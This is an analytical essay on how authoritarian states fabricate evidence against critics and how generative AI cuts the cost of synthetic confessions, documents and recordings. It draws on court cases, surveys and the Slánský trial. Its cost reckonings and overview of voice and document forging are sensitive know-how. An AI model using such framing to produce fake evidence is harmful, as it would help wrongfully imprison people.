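# Cheap synthetic evidence and political prosecution in authoritarian states

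## Kinds of false evidence in political trials

On 10 May 2016, police in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, arrested two students, Giyas Ibrahimov and Bayram Mammadov, hours after they painted political slogans on a statue of the country's former president. Both men confessed in writing to heroin trafficking, and the courts sentenced each to ten years in prison. In *Ibrahimov and Mammadov v. Azerbaijan* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had ill-treated the men to make them confess, that the way officers had searched them cast doubt on the heroin evidence, and that the real purpose of the detention was to punish them for the graffiti.

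Authoritarian governments, which face no real electoral contest and usually control their courts, have long used false evidence to prosecute opponents. The best-known examples are the Moscow trials of 1936 to 1938, which were show trials, meaning public trials that a regime stages after deciding the verdict. In the last of them, 20 of the 21 defendants pleaded guilty to plots that were almost entirely invented, according to a 2022 article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Three things have limited this practice. False evidence took money and skill to make, people who helped make it could talk, and people beyond the regime's reach could check it. Generative AI, meaning software that produces new audio, video, images or text, is relevant to all three. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), synthetic media went from a research curiosity to routine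 production within four years, while the court rules on authenticating digital evidence are decades older.

### The main terms

*Fabricated evidence* is the broadest term, covering any object, record or statement that someone made or altered to show something that did not happen. Examples include a letter in forged handwriting and a police report of a meeting that never took place.

*Planted evidence* is a real object or file that someone puts where investigators will "find" it. A parcel of heroin under a mattress, for example, proves little until somebody records who found it, where and when, so planting nearly always requires a fabricated record too.

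In the Baku case, both men alleged that police had planted the drugs. The European Court never ruled directly on that allegation, but it examined the police files closely. The tip-offs that supposedly started the two cases named only a "Giyas" and a "Bayram" living in Baku, yet officers identified the right men within hours without any recorded inquiry. They searched both men at a police building rather than at the place of arrest, and filmed nothing, although their instructions provided for video. They were supposedly after traffickers but did not look for cash, scales or packaging. The two cases were officially unrelated, but their files matched so closely that the judges thought the wording had been copied and pasted.

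In a Russian case, a court did confirm that police planted evidence. Police arrested Ivan Golunov, an investigative reporter, in Moscow in June 2019. Investigators later concluded that officers had planted mephedrone and cocaine in his backpack and flat, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Policemen Jailed for Planting Drugs on Russian Journalist* (2021). The authorities dropped the case five days after his arrest, following a large public campaign in his support. Meduza's *Ex-police officers in Golunov case sentenced to between 5 and 12 years* (2021) reports that two years later a court convicted five former officers of falsifying evidence, among other crimes, and sentenced them to between five and twelve years. Golunov never stood trial. In the previous case the target was convicted, but the planting remains an allegation.

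A *coerced confession* is a statement of guilt, often scripted, obtained by threats, torture or pressure on relatives. Ibrahimov said that officers dictated his confession and told him to name an Iranian seller called "Akram". A coerced confession is also fabricated when the events in it did not happen, but torture can extract true statements too.

*Synthetic evidence* is fabricated evidence whose content comes from a generative AI model. The term describes only how the evidence was made, so a synthetic email can also be planted evidence if someone copies it onto a suspect's laptop. Researchers have begun to study synthetic evidence as its own category. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) uses the term "synthetic legal evidence" and pairs authentic images with AI-made counterparts to test whether people and machines can tell them apart. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models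 for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) distinguishes the entry of such material into proceedings from the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains from being able to call genuine evidence fake.

### What the terms leave out

Propaganda may be as false as a forged exhibit, but no court weighs it. Two men facing drug charges in Baku said the police wanted them to confess to the charges and to apologize in front of television cameras for graffiti. The confession was evidence, while the apology, which both refused to give, would have been propaganda. The same material can also serve as both, as when a regime broadcasts a statement and its prosecutors later rely on it.

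In entrapment, an official induces a real act. If an undercover officer talks a student into selling heroin, the sale is genuine, and the objection is to how the crime came about.

Prosecution under a vague or oppressive law also rests on something the accused actually did or failed to do. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the dissolution of Memorial, a human rights group that documented Soviet repression, ostensibly because it had not properly labelled itself a "foreign agent", as Russian law requires of organisations that receive money from abroad. Nobody needed to forge evidence, because the law made improper labelling grounds for closure. A government that can write such laws has less need of forgery.

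### Two hard cases

Suppose police secretly record an activist who tells a meeting, "If we burn the police station, we are finished." An editor removes the first word and the last three, and the court hears "we burn the police station". Although the activist spoke every word, the recording is fabricated, because someone altered it to show a statement that the activist did not make. It is not synthetic, because no model generated any of the sound. If the editor had used a voice model to smooth the join with a new syllable, only that syllable would be synthetic. A prosecutor who plays two minutes of an hour-long recording, tells the court so and hands over the rest has not fabricated evidence, even if the selection is unfair, because the court is not led to mistake a cut recording for a continuous one.

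Cuts of this sort need no AI. WITNESS (2021), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, reported that the journalists, activists and fact-checkers it consulted wanted more attention to "shallowfakes", which are lightly edited footage or real footage in a false context.

The other hard case is a real person who reads out a script. In March 2021, weeks after the army seized power in Myanmar, a video appeared in which Phyo Min Thein, a senior politician then in detention, described visiting the ousted leader Aung San Suu Kyi and giving her silk, food, US dollars and gold bars. His face looked distorted and his voice sounded wrong. According to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?*, the historian Thant Myint U, who had met him dozens of times, wrote that the voice was not like his at all. Many people in Myanmar concluded that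 the video was a deepfake, a synthetic recording of a real person, and some ran it through an online detector, which rated it over 90 per cent fake.

They were probably wrong. Sam Gregory of WITNESS said in the Coconuts news article *Is this guy for real?* that a forced confession was more likely and that video compression explained the visual flaws. Fear and reading from cards could account for the stiffness. A later MediaCommons commentary, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, calls the detectors' verdict erroneous.

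By the definitions above, the video is a coerced confession if the army forced it, which the circumstances suggest but no court has established. It is not synthetic, because a man did speak those words on camera. It is fabricated if the gifts of gold never took place, but even a flawless detector of synthetic media could only have shown that the recording was genuine, not whether the statement was true. The military government first used the statements as propaganda and later brought corruption charges against Aung San Suu Kyi that built on them.

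### Four audiences

A false exhibit in a political trial has to satisfy the judge, the regime's own officials, the public or foreign governments, and these audiences have different requirements.

The judge in a political trial is seldom independent but still has to write a judgment, and needs evidence to put in it. In *The Process of Punishment*, the opening chapter of her book *Undue Process*, the political scientist Fiona Shen-Bayh notes that rulers cannot simply fill the bench with loyalists, because judges need legal qualifications. Rulers can instead limit judges' tenure, or dismiss, detain or even murder those who defy them. In Moscow, fear did much to keep judges obedient. One judge who had sentenced a Soviet marshal to death predicted that he would be tried next, and most members of that tribunal were later shot.

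The regime's own officials watch these trials for a different reason. *Strategies of Repression* (Shen-Bayh 2018) compiled records of 2,563 threats to rulers in seven African countries between 1957 and 1994. Rulers were more likely to take rivals from within the regime to court, and more likely to use detention or violence without trial against opponents outside it. Shen-Bayh argues that an internal rival divides the officials on whom the ruler depends, and that a trial gathers them in one room, where each can see the others going along with the story. *When persecution becomes prosecution* (Shen-Bayh 2022) illustrates this with Kenya's sedition trial of 1971, in which the press covered tearful testimony and confessions on the stand, the court convicted every defendant, and nobody was surprised. If she is right, a clumsy forgery may work about as well as a good one for this audience, since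 the trial is meant to show them that resistance fails. Trying insiders rather than outsiders is only a tendency, though, since the government took the Baku students to court even though they were clearly outsiders.

The public is harder to command. *Disguised Repression*, by Pan, Xu and Xu, reports a survey experiment in which charging a dissident with a non-political crime lowered people's view of the dissident's morals and their willingness to protest on the dissident's behalf. Disguising repression this way requires more evidence. A political charge can rest on the defendant's own speeches, but a state that brings a heroin charge in place of a graffiti charge needs drugs as evidence.

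Regimes that want trade, aid or respectability care what foreign governments think. Stalin had the Moscow trials filmed and admitted foreign journalists and diplomats, despite the risk that they would realize the trials were staged. The charges included putting nails and powdered glass in butter. Some observers were scornful, but the American ambassador was convinced. So was Denis Pritt, a British lawyer and member of parliament who attended the 1936 trial and declared the confessions correct.

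### How generative models make evidence

A generative model is a program that developers have adjusted on a very large number of examples until its output follows the same statistical patterns. Its operator can give it samples of a person's voice, face or writing, or of an office's documents, and choose what the imitation says or shows. To imitate a voice, a model trained on many speakers converts a short recording of the target into numbers that describe how that person sounds, then produces matching speech from any typed text. Many image and video models start from random noise and remove it in small steps until the picture matches a written description and some photographs of the target. Other programs map one person's expressions onto another person's face, frame by frame. For a document, a language model writes the text in the style of sample letters from the same office, and an image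 model renders it as a scan with a matching letterhead, stamp and signature. For a chat log, a language model writes new messages with the slang, spelling and punctuation of a person's real ones, and an ordinary program sets them in the layout of a messaging app.

### When forging pays

A simple reckoning helps to keep track of what such tools change. Let B be the benefit that a regime expects from a piece of false evidence, C the cost of producing it, p the chance of exposure and L the loss if exposure comes. Forging pays when

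B > C + p × L

Exposure here means public proof that the evidence was fabricated, whether or not the court accepts it. The old limits appear on the right-hand side. C is the cost of good forgeries. The value of p depends on insiders, who know of the fabrication because they helped make, handle or approve the evidence, and on outsiders who can check a fact the evidence mentions, such as a hotel, a flight or a room.

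Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of a forgery (B) is 100, the cost of producing it (C) is 30 and the loss if it is exposed (L) is 200. Forging is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below (100 − 30) / 200, or 35 per cent. If AI cuts the production cost to 1, the threshold rises to 49.5 per cent. A regime that faces a 40 per cent chance of exposure would not have forged before and now would. At a 50 per cent chance, forging would bring no net gain even if production were free. The effect of cheaper production therefore depends on how likely exposure is and how much damage it does.

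Exposure of planted evidence often does a government little harm. The European Court ordered Azerbaijan to pay Ibrahimov and Mammadov 30,000 euros each in compensation and 6,000 each in costs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Political Graffiti Behind Bogus Jailing in Azerbaijan* (2020). The total was 72,000 euros, for a prosecution that had kept two critics locked up for nearly three years before a pardon released them. In the Golunov case the consequences were severe, but they fell on five officers and on two senior policemen whom President Putin sacked, and hardly at all on the government. An officer who plants drugs can therefore risk much more than a government that tolerates the practice.

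The inequality is only an aid to thought, since real cases provide no figures for any of its four quantities. B makes sense only in comparison with the alternatives, because a vague law or a beating may achieve the same result without a forger. The terms also depend on each other. Each extra helper raises C and also raises p, because one more person can talk, so a tool that replaces helpers lowers both.

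## Why regimes that control the courts still want evidence

The benefit, B, needs the most explaining in that calculation, because a ruler who controls the court can get a conviction without any evidence. Lavrenti Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, lost the power struggle that followed Stalin's death, and was tried, convicted and executed in a single day in December 1953. The winners could have disposed of him quietly, using methods he had developed himself. In *Undue Process*, Shen-Bayh asks why rulers in this position bother with a trial. A further question is why those who choose to hold a trial bother with evidence.

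Scholars have mostly explained political trials in one of two ways. One explanation is that trials conceal persecution by making it look like justice. Evidence would then matter a great deal, because the trial would have to resemble a genuine one. Shen-Bayh doubts that trials conceal much. Stalin wanted people to see his show trials, secret detention hides more than a public hearing does, and human rights groups are seldom fooled. Russian courts convicted the opposition politician Alexei Navalny of fraud and embezzlement, which kept him out of local elections but arguably raised his profile. When a court sent him to prison in February 2021, tens of thousands of people protested.

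On the coordination view, a trial shows the ruler's supporters that he is willing to be bound by rules. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, supporters meet in court and watch how the ruler treats one of their own. If he follows the procedure, they have some reason to trust his promises. Evidence would matter here too, but only if it were good, because officials who can see that a colleague went to prison on invented evidence will conclude that loyalty does not protect them.

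### The trial as a show for officials

Shen-Bayh's own theory keeps the audience of officials but drops the idea that the ruler is restraining himself. It starts from the fact that a ruler needs other people to make the arrests, run the prisons and slander the victims in the newspapers. An opposition party threatens all of these people, so they usually unite against it with little persuasion. Uniting them against a rival from within the regime is harder, because some of them may benefit from the ruler's fall. When Ghana's military ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, lost power in 1978, his deputy replaced him, and the other members of the junta kept their positions or rose to better ones.

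The ruler also cannot tell who is loyal, because officials hide their sympathies when his hold on power looks weak. If he strikes at random, he gives loyal people a reason to turn on him. Idi Amin of Uganda alienated much of what remained of his coalition in 1977, when two ministers and an archbishop died in a suspicious car crash. A year later his vice-president was hurt in another crash, and part of the army mutinied. The fighting spilled into Tanzania and led to the war that removed Amin.

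A ruler needs his officials' support before he punishes one of them. Watching each other go along with a trial wins him that support, because an official who privately doubts the ruler will still obey if he expects everyone else to. The officials hear a short story in which the rival rebelled, failed, and will now be punished. A broad charge such as treason leaves out why he rebelled. Shen-Bayh concludes that "truth is largely irrelevant here".

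Clumsy evidence may be good enough for officials. At Kenya's 1971 sedition trial, the attorney general told the court that the alleged plotters' odds of success had been "a million to one", and defendants without lawyers begged President Kenyatta for forgiveness. This made the plot look foolish, which served Kenyatta better than carefully showing that it had been dangerous. Scripted confessions suit trials of this kind well.

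### Who went to trial

Shen-Bayh's records cover 2,563 people accused of plotting against the government in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda or Zambia. She assembled the cases from more than 2,000 British government documents and 5,000 newspaper reports, and included a person only if two sources mentioned the case. She classed members of the ruling party and the armed forces as regime insiders, and members of opposition groups as outsiders.

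Her statistical model puts the chance of a trial at over 90 per cent for people within the regime and 18 per cent for people outside it. Within the regime, soldiers almost always got a trial, and ruling-party politicians got one about 60 per cent of the time. Politicians who had defected to the opposition had a 15 per cent chance, close to the 19 per cent for people who had always belonged to it. Rulers apparently saw no point in using a trial to teach loyalty when the defendant had already left the regime.

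Presidents also granted clemency far more often after a trial. Among people who went to court, 956 went to prison and 686 received pardons or reduced sentences. Among those punished without trial, the figures were 1,151 and 79. Shen-Bayh reports clemency rates of more than 70 per cent and about 7 per cent, which match the number granted clemency divided by the number imprisoned. The first rate would be nearer 42 per cent if none of those granted clemency were also counted as imprisoned, but the gap is wide either way. She takes this to mean that the trial had already served its purpose.

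These figures support the claim about who gets a trial better than the claim about what trials achieve. For the second claim she relies on Kenya, where Kenyatta postponed local elections less than a month after the verdicts and met little resistance. A similar attempt in 1965 had brought members of his own party onto the streets. But that is one case, and by 1971 he had also banned the main opposition party. The records also probably miss many secret detentions, so the true chance of a trial was probably lower for both groups. Some of the plots may have been invented, which she accepts because she is studying whom rulers chose to punish. Her data therefore cannot show how much evidence the courts heard.

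Shen-Bayh also notes that treason and sedition trials now seem less common than corruption cases, perhaps because foreign scrutiny has forced rulers to be more careful. This increases the need for evidence, because prosecutors in a corruption case have to identify the money, the accounts and the person who paid.

### Charging critics with ordinary crimes

Pan and colleagues argue that charging dissidents with non-political crimes, which they call disguised repression, works by taking away the moral standing on which a dissident's influence depends. To test this, they surveyed 1,065 people in China online in 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education based on the urban population. Everyone read criticisms of the government by an unnamed public figure. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read nothing about punishment. The other three read that the critic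 had received three years in prison, with each group given a different charge: spreading harmful information (a political crime), tax evasion, or soliciting prostitutes and group licentiousness.

The *Online Appendix* to Pan, Xu and Xu (2026) gives the effects on the original scales. The table shows how much each ordinary charge changed the answers compared with the political charge.

| Question | Tax evasion | Soliciting prostitutes |
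|---|---|---|
| Support for the critic (1 to 5) | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| Arrest was reasonable (0 to 10) | +1.05 | +1.10 |
| Would express solidarity online (27% on average) | −10 points | −9 points |
| Critic committed the crime (0 to 10) | +0.84 | +1.08 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the effect of the tax charge on support. A random third of the sample also rated the critic's morals. The tax evasion charge lowered these ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, and the prostitution charge lowered them by about half of one. Among respondents who wanted to read more, about two thirds of those who had seen the political charge chose to read about the critic's politics rather than his private life, compared with about 40 per cent of those who had seen an ordinary charge.

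The result on fear was weaker. Among 307 respondents who said they sometimes criticised policy online and who held looser moral standards, the prostitution charge made them more likely to side with the government on sensitive questions. The researchers call this finding suggestive because it relies on respondents' own reports that they were critics.

Another result complicates the case for evidence. Most of the critic's loss of popularity came from being prosecuted at all, whatever the charge. People who read of no punishment rated the critic one point higher on the five-point scale than people who read of the political charge, and charging an ordinary crime instead added comparatively little to that loss. The choice of an ordinary crime had more effect on whether people thought the arrest reasonable and whether they would speak up.

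Secondly, the respondents saw no evidence, only a sentence about a charge and a prison term. After reading it, 89 per cent rated their belief in the critic's guilt at five or more out of ten. For half of the respondents, the researchers added that the critic had confessed, which made no detectable difference. A line of text is a poor substitute for a televised confession, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Still, these respondents needed little persuading. In a separate 2018 survey, about 85 per cent of people in China expressed confidence in the courts.

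### The arrests of 2013

As a check outside the survey, Pan and colleagues studied a crackdown on critics who used Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They identified 28 people the authorities had arrested before or during the second half of 2013. Seventeen faced political accusations, such as "gathering crowds to disrupt public order", and eleven non-political ones. They then collected about 13.7 million posts that mentioned these 28 people.

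Before the crackdown, the critics accused of ordinary crimes had been discussed much more widely than those accused of political crimes. The investor Xue Manzi, whom police accused of soliciting prostitutes, had more than 10 million followers. After the arrests, mentions of the first group fell sharply, while mentions of the second rose. Calls for release also made up a smaller share of the posts about the first group.

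The researchers used a language model to classify each post as for, against or neutral towards the critic. Before the arrests, 42 per cent of posts about critics who would face political accusations were favourable, compared with 40 per cent for those who would be accused of ordinary crimes. Afterwards, the favourable share rose to 58 per cent for critics accused of political offences and fell to 28 per cent for those accused of ordinary crimes. The share of hostile posts about the latter group rose from 16 to 51 per cent.

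This pattern is striking, but the authorities chose who faced which accusation, so something else about the critics may explain part of it. Weibo also closed accounts and deleted posts, and a database that collected posts daily would have missed some of the deletions. The line between the groups is also blurry, because four of the eleven "non-political" cases involved charges about things people said: two for profiting from spreading rumours, one for libel and one for false accusation. The researchers present the study as a test of whether their argument fits a real crackdown, not as proof of cause.

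### Where fabrication comes in

Together, the survey and the arrests suggest that a ruler gains by presenting a critic as a tax cheat or a customer of prostitutes. Such a charge needs evidence of an ordinary crime, and if the critic has not committed one, someone has to fabricate the evidence.

Pan and colleagues think governments fabricate charges less often than one might expect. Governments prefer to charge critics with things they really did, because people can check a false accusation. If police name a place that does not exist, or a security camera shows that the critic was never at the alleged scene, the government looks worse than before. Laws that almost everybody breaks are a safer basis for charges. Chinese businesses, for example, face nominal tax rates so high that evasion is common, and the state can choose when to enforce the law.

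Finding a real offence takes time, however, and the case then has to go through something like normal procedure. The researchers therefore expect governments to save disguised repression for critics with large followings. Fabrication is an alternative that becomes attractive when the search for a real offence is slow or finds nothing, so critics with clean records are the most exposed to it. Cheaper fabrication would let governments use disguised repression against less prominent people as well, provided that checking the evidence remained difficult.

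### Does the arrest alone do the work?

The large effect of the political charge in the survey points to a serious objection, that repression may generate its own support. *Authoritarian cue effect of state repression* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-wave experiment with around 3,000 people in mainland China. Respondents read about six cases of online speech and guessed whether the police would punish the speakers. The researchers told only one group that police had detained the speakers in all six cases. That group judged the speech more harmful to society than the other group did, and favoured heavier regulation of online speech. Zhu and colleagues infer that citizens treat a punishment as a sign that the punished behaviour was bad.

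If so, a government hardly needs proof, because the arrest itself persuades people. But the cue changes opinions about an act, whereas evidence in an ordinary criminal case connects a person with an act that people already condemn. People in Baku already thought heroin trafficking was wrong. The cue effect is therefore a stronger argument against disguising repression as ordinary crime than against producing evidence to support the disguise. It suggests that the government could have prosecuted the graffiti openly and persuaded many people.

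However, open prosecution may not persuade the people who matter most to the government. In the Weibo study, posts about critics arrested on political accusations became more favourable after the arrests. Perhaps the cue works on bystanders with no settled view, but not on people who already follow a critic and know what he said and why. Access to other information probably matters too. *Censorship and the impact of repression on dissent* (2023) used a panel survey spanning the repression of election protests in Moldova in 2009, and found that repression could lower support for the opposition and raise support for the government where people had few alternative sources of news.

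Regimes with vague laws can convict critics without fabricating evidence. China can imprison a critic for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", and Tanzania charged the opposition leader Tundu Lissu with treason over words he had spoken in public. But Pan and colleagues point out that the Chinese authorities accused Xue Manzi, who had mobilised followers online, of soliciting prostitutes when they could have used such laws against him. Since they could have convicted him either way, the ordinary charge must have had another advantage, most likely the damage to his reputation.

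### Hiding repression and showing it

*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) formally models when a regime represses openly and when it does so in secret. Activists first decide whether to organise. The regime knows whether their success would be good or bad for the public, but the public does not. If they do organise, the regime gives in, represses them openly, or represses them in secret at some cost. The public sees concessions and open repression but otherwise sees nothing. It then decides whether to protest.

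In equilibrium, the regime represses every organised activist in secret whenever the cost of hiding is below a certain threshold. When hiding costs more than that, it openly represses all the harmful activists but only some of the beneficial ones, because giving in to the beneficial ones hurts it less. A rational public therefore thinks worse of activists whom it sees the regime repress. If q is the public's initial belief that the activists are beneficial and q′ its belief after seeing repression, then

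q′ / (1 − q′) = κ × q / (1 − q)

where κ is how often the regime openly represses beneficial activists, relative to harmful ones. Suppose the public begins with a belief of 65 per cent, and the regime openly represses beneficial activists half as often as harmful ones. The belief then falls to 48 per cent. This gives the cue effect a rational basis, and it also shows where the effect should fail. If people think that the regime represses good and bad activists alike, κ is 1 and an arrest tells them nothing about the person arrested. Such people would need some other reason to believe the charge, and evidence could provide one.

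Titova and colleagues treat fabricated non-political charges as a way to hide repression. In their model, when hiding repression becomes easier, total repression rises and open repression falls, because the regime switches from open to hidden methods and stops making some concessions. Synthetic evidence could make repression easier to hide, and an observer who counted only openly political trials might then conclude that the government was becoming more tolerant.

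However, the model fits false drug convictions only loosely, because it leaves out the main benefit that Pan and colleagues describe. In the model, hidden repression produces no news, and the public's opinion of the activists stays the same. A false drug conviction produces a great deal of news and is meant to change that opinion.

Its empirical support is also thin. Under Brazil's military government, from 1964 to 1979, years with more secret political killings tended to have less book censorship, which the regime practised openly. The correlation is −0.45 across 16 annual observations and is significant only by a lenient test. For Russia from 2020 to 2025, estimates put total repression close to its maximum throughout, while open repression grew. The index of total repression is 1 minus a quantity that depends on how far open repression lowers approval of the opposition. If approval drops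 from 30 to 28 per cent in a month when half the days saw open repression, the index is still about 0.99. Slow-moving opinion polls therefore produce a value near the maximum almost automatically.

### Where false evidence is worth most

False evidence is most useful to a regime against a well-known critic with a clean record and many loosely attached followers. Against an obscure activist, a vague law or a few months' detention is enough. A rival from within the regime may well have real corruption to expose, and officials watch his trial to learn who is in charge. Committed supporters of a dissident are unlikely to believe any evidence the state presents.

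Evidence is most useful for persuading people who trust the courts enough to be swayed by a conviction but have enough other information to ask what it rests on. People who trust the courts completely will believe the charge without proof, as most of the Chinese respondents did, and those who distrust them completely will reject any proof. The middle group also includes foreign governments that want to keep doing business and need a reason to treat the case as an ordinary criminal matter. People in this group are also the most likely to check the evidence, and a government loses their trust if a forgery is exposed.

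## The cost of making false evidence

A regime's false evidence has to be fairly good, because the people the regime most needs to persuade are also the most likely to look closely. Before generative AI, making it took a great deal of labour. Scripted confessions probably took the most, because officials had to break a person's resistance and then teach him a part. The trial of Rudolf Slánský in Prague in November 1952 is an unusually well-documented example.

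### A year's work in Prague

Slánský had been general secretary of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. Hungary and Bulgaria had already held similar trials of communist leaders, and Stalin wanted one in Czechoslovakia. Shortly after midnight on 24 November 1951, security officers seized Slánský at his house, put a hood over his head and drove him to Ruzyně, a prison he had helped to build. When he wrote to the party leaders protesting his innocence, the security service told him to stop writing silly letters and start confessing.

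Slánský's cellmate was an informer, told to keep him awake and persuade him that a full confession was the only way out. Teams of interrogators took turns while Slánský stood. He admitted political mistakes but not treason, and he argued over every phrase the interrogators tried to put in the record. At the end of January 1952 he tried to kill himself in an interrogation room. A prison doctor revived him, and from then on the officers chained him by the leg to a ring in the wall. Soon he was ready to sign whatever they gave him. According to the Czech National Archives' *Film and audio recordings*, the investigation of some defendants took more than a year, and the interrogators submitted their plans to Soviet advisers throughout.

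Drafting the indictment was a separate job. The chief interrogator tried but could not make it plausible, so two of the Soviet advisers wrote it, and President Klement Gottwald revised parts of it. Four full-time translators turned the interrogation records into Russian for the advisers and for Stalin. In the spring of 1952 the advisers and senior interrogators chose the final fourteen defendants. They wanted a supposed traitor from every important branch of the state, and people who would keep to the script.

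The security service then rehearsed each defendant. All of them had to memorise their testimony, according to Radio Prague's *November 1952*. The service also bugged the offices of the prosecutors and defence lawyers, and the minister's staff read the transcripts every day. At least two of the defence lawyers were also informers.

The show trial lasted eight days. The Czech National Archives (2020) list 183 surviving tapes of it, with about 62 hours of sound. The chief prosecutor's closing speech took two hours and 43 minutes. The five defence lawyers spoke for 82 minutes in total, less than six minutes per defendant. The court sentenced eleven of the fourteen defendants to death. Czechoslovak Radio broadcast selected parts of the trial, and a state studio made newsreels.

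After the Slánský trial, the security service paid bonuses to 321 officers, promoted another 154 and commended 70 guards. Not all of them can have questioned a prisoner, but the numbers are a rough indication of how many people worked on a trial of fourteen defendants. The work had also begun long before Slánský's arrest. The Spectator (1969) reports that the police arrested the first of the accused, deputy minister Evžen Löbl, in November 1949, three years before the trial opened.

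Much of this effort was wasted. According to Dewar's *The Modern Inquisition* (1953), the authorities first announced that a party official called Otto Šling had plotted to murder Slánský. Czech radio also broadcast an alleged confession in which Šling said he had murdered his own mother. After Slánský's arrest, the authorities had to change the story. They accused the two men of plotting together to murder Gottwald and did not repeat the claim about Šling's mother.

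The finished script was still poor. One witness quoted the British politician Herbert Morrison as calling a left-wing Labour colleague "a staunch champion of British imperialism", which is how a Soviet newspaper might have put it. Dewar argued that interrogators who had shouted the same phrases for months could no longer write in any other style. The spelling also showed Russian authorship, since the transcript turns the Slovak name Holdoš into "Goldos". Russian has no letter for h and usually replaces it with g.

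The historian Karel Kaplan later reconstructed the preparations almost day by day from party documents, interviews and the reports of cell informers. According to a review of his study in The New York Review of Books, torture and humiliation first produced confessions that seemed sincere, then memorised performances, and finally nearly all of the convicted humbly asked to be executed. Those requests may be the hardest part to imitate, since they required a living person to make them in public.

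### Confessions for Chinese television

Chinese police have produced televised confessions in a similar way, although usually for a few minutes of news rather than a week in court. For its report *Scripted and Staged* (2018), the human rights organisation Safeguard Defenders searched English and Chinese news reports for televised confessions by high-profile detainees between July 2013 and February 2018. It found 45 broadcasts with 37 main confessors, and recorded the setting, the type of case, its outcome and the kinds of statement each person made. It also interviewed or took written testimony from twelve people. Eight had appeared on television, two had recorded confessions that never aired, one had refused, and one was the daughter of a man who had appeared three times.

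Many of the detainees were in "residential surveillance at a designated location", which allows police to hold a suspect in solitary confinement for up to six months outside the ordinary detention system. Police threatened detainees and their relatives. The lawyer Wang Yu refused to speak when officers took her to a television studio in August 2015. Two months later they showed her a police photograph of her sixteen-year-old son, whom they had caught trying to leave the country. She memorised the lines they wrote and recited them to the camera on an interrogation computer. They told her the recording was for a police chief, but it aired on national television.

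Officers usually wrote the script from a statement the detainee had already signed. Some gave it to the detainee as a list of questions and answers. They supplied clothes, corrected facial expressions and told one man to sob. Lam Wing-kee, a Hong Kong bookseller, made about a dozen recordings, each with three or four people present besides his two interrogators. One took place in a mock courtroom, where a policewoman in civilian clothes played a witness. Another detainee, whom the researchers call Wen, estimated that seven hours of filming produced a minute or two on air.

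Even a long shoot could fail. Police later tried to get a second confession from Wang Yu and spent weeks on retakes, but her treatment in custody had damaged her memory. They eventually displayed her lines in large type on a computer screen, but the recording never aired.

The twelve witnesses are not a random sample, since people in prison could not take part and many others were afraid to. People who had confessed willingly had little reason to come forward. About 40 per cent of the broadcasts concerned ordinary suspects, such as a man who had beaten a woman to death in a restaurant, and some of those confessions were presumably true. But the broadcasts support parts of the testimony. In what looks like a single interview with the Swedish publisher Gui Minhai, his T-shirt changes from grey to black. At least five of the 37 main confessors later stood trial for different crimes from those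 in their broadcasts, and at least eight went free without charge. The researchers conclude that those eight were released in exchange for confessing, which is plausible, though the police may simply have had weak cases against some of them. Safeguard Defenders' *Submission*, which it made with Human Rights Watch and other groups after publishing the study, still described the practice as widespread.

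### What generative tools save

Police forces do not publish what they spend on forgery, so the best evidence on what AI saves comes from a related field, propaganda. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) held 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials who try to counter propaganda. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants, influencers and advertisers.

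These makers valued AI more for variety, new formats and languages than for realism, which older editing methods could often achieve. An Indian influencer explained that a person paid to write dozens of captions soon repeats himself, and fact-checkers notice. ChatGPT kept the captions different enough to escape attention. Consultants turned written messages into videos, and one from the north could now work anywhere in India because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him.

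A language model would have helped the scriptwriters in Prague, because it can give each of the fourteen defendants a different way of speaking and would not write "Goldos". Fact-checkers in Taiwan had long relied on a similar clue, because propagandists from mainland China made mistakes when converting simplified characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan. Daepp and colleagues found that AI helps propagandists avoid these mistakes.

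Daepp and colleagues cite studies from 2024 showing that most people cannot tell AI-made text, audio and images from real ones. Their own examples include footage of an American congressman altered so that he appeared to back a party in Taiwan, and candidates' speeches dubbed into languages the candidates had not used. Someone with the same skills could fake an activist's voice message or a year of chat messages.

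The price was already very low during the researchers' fieldwork. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, charged one dollar a month in 2024. Indian fact-checkers still saw people use the service less after the fee was introduced, because paying linked users to identifiable accounts. People who made fakes worried mainly about prosecution and damage to their reputations. A security service forging evidence for its own government has little reason to fear that government's prosecutors, and it doesn't need to open an account. Technologists told the researchers that they ran openly available models on their own machines, which also let them avoid the restrictions that companies build into their products.

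Even cheap software replaces labour only where labour is expensive. Indian operators used AI to vary the wording of posts but kept paying people to publish them, because their labour was cheap. Interrogators may also be cheap in a country that already employs many of them.

### A staged confession and a synthetic one

A rough calculation illustrates the difference in cost. Suppose police hold a detainee for 180 days with one guard on duty around the clock. They question him 70 times, about as often as police questioned one man in the Chinese study, who never gave in. Each session takes two officers three hours. The script and rehearsals take another 40 hours of work, and a crew of four spends seven hours filming. For a synthetic confession, suppose one technician spends a day on the script and another day generating and checking the video. The session length, the preparation times and the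 wage of $10 an hour are guesses.

| Hours of work | Staged | Synthetic, person in custody | Synthetic, person at liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | 4,320 | 4,320 | 0 |
| Interrogation | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| Script and rehearsal | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Filming or generating | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 4,808 | 4,336 | 16 |
| Cost at $10 an hour | $48,080 | $43,360 | $160 |

The price of the software hardly affects the result, because a tool that cost $1,000 instead of $1 would still be far cheaper than the interrogators it replaced. The result depends much more on whether the cost of the guards is included.

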